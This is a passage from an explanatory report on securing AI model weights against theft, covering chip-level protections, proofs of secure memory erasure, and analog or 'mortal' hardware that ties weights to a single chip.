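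Current chips still do not fully protect weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to an accelerator may still recover unencrypted weights from its memory. It proposes scattering the weights around the memory to make the raw contents harder to interpret. An approved program might also leak weights even if each of its operations looks harmless by itself, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the whole sequence.

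RAND recommends going further and building hardware that stores the weights, runs and fine-tunes the model, and cannot output the weights. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a similar tamper-resistant module eighth. Such hardware would also restrict the model owner's researchers, who could no longer examine or change individual weights as they liked.

The ceiling of 640 chips disappears if one complete set of unencrypted weights gets out.

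### Proofs of erasure

Suppose the owner finds someone with a stolen copy, and that person agrees to delete it. A proof of secure erasure lets the owner check a device from a distance. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the usual method, which fills the device's memory with random data and then asks a question about that data. In outline:

1. The owner sends enough random data to fill the entire memory.
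2. Once it has arrived, the owner sends a new random number.
3. The device must quickly return a result, such as a hash, that depends on the number and all of the data.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device filled with it has no room for anything else. If a device with 4 TB of storage secretly kept the 2 TB example model, it could hold only half of the random data and would almost certainly give a wrong answer when tested. The owner has to know exactly how much storage the device has, because the test wouldn't detect a copy on a hidden drive.

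The device can also cheat by having another computer store the random data and calculate the answer, which lets the device keep the weights. Most earlier methods therefore required the device to have no outside contact during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) developed three methods that allow outside contact if it is fairly slow, because the device then can't consult the other computer in time to answer.

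Even a perfect proof covers only one device during one test. The holder may have copied the weights to another drive the day before, or may download them again an hour later. After the LLaMA leak, Meta would have needed to find every downloader, ask each one for a proof, and trust them all to present every drive they owned.

Proofs of erasure are more useful for copies the owner already knows about. A company could require a proof from every listed machine when it closes a data centre or when a customer returns a licensed model. If the machines holding all 25 known copies of the example model pass, the owner knows that those machines no longer hold it, but not whether unlisted copies exist.

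### Weights in analog hardware

Copying would lose quality again if weights existed only as physical quantities. Some experimental chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. A voltage V across a cell with conductance G produces a current of G × V. When several cells feed the same wire, their currents add up to

G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

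This is the sum of weights times inputs that a neuron calculates, and the chip computes it without moving the weights, which saves energy.

To copy such a chip, someone has to measure every cell and set the cells of another chip to match. Both steps introduce errors, so each copy is worse than the one it was made from, as with tape. But the model might still survive many generations of copying. If the first copy has a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB and the model still works at 24 dB, roughly the ratio that 4-bit rounding produces, it would last about 40 generations.

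The loss could be much greater if the weights were adapted to one particular chip. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed training models directly on imprecise analog hardware, so that each model would learn to use the quirks of its own chip. Its weights would then be of little use on another chip. He called this "mortal computation", because what the model had learned would die with the hardware. He wanted to make models much cheaper and less power-hungry, not to prevent theft.

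Mortal weights, which work only on the chip that learned them, would be as hard for their owner to copy as for a thief. A company could not keep an exact backup or install one trained model on 1,000 servers. It would have to train each chip separately, and the chips would give slightly different answers, so hashes, signatures and exact reruns would no longer work. Standard training methods also need a precise description of the calculation, which imprecise hardware doesn't provide. Hinton's alternative training method was somewhat slower and did slightly worse on several small test problems. To pass on what one chip had learned, he suggested distillation, which trains another chip on the first one's answers. A thief with enough of those answers could do the same.

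Today's analog chips offer much less protection than Hinton's idea would. Engineers usually train the model on digital computers and then write the weights to the chip, so a thief can still copy the original file. The chips also hold far fewer weights than leading models have. A research chip that IBM described in 2023 had 35 million memory cells, so even with one cell per weight, the example model would need nearly 29,000 such chips.

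*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. One uses the tiny differences between chips from the same factory as a fingerprint, so the model works properly only on the matching chip. The weights are still sent as digital files, however. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. The owner could then update the model only by making new chips, and the factory would still need a digital design file containing every weight.
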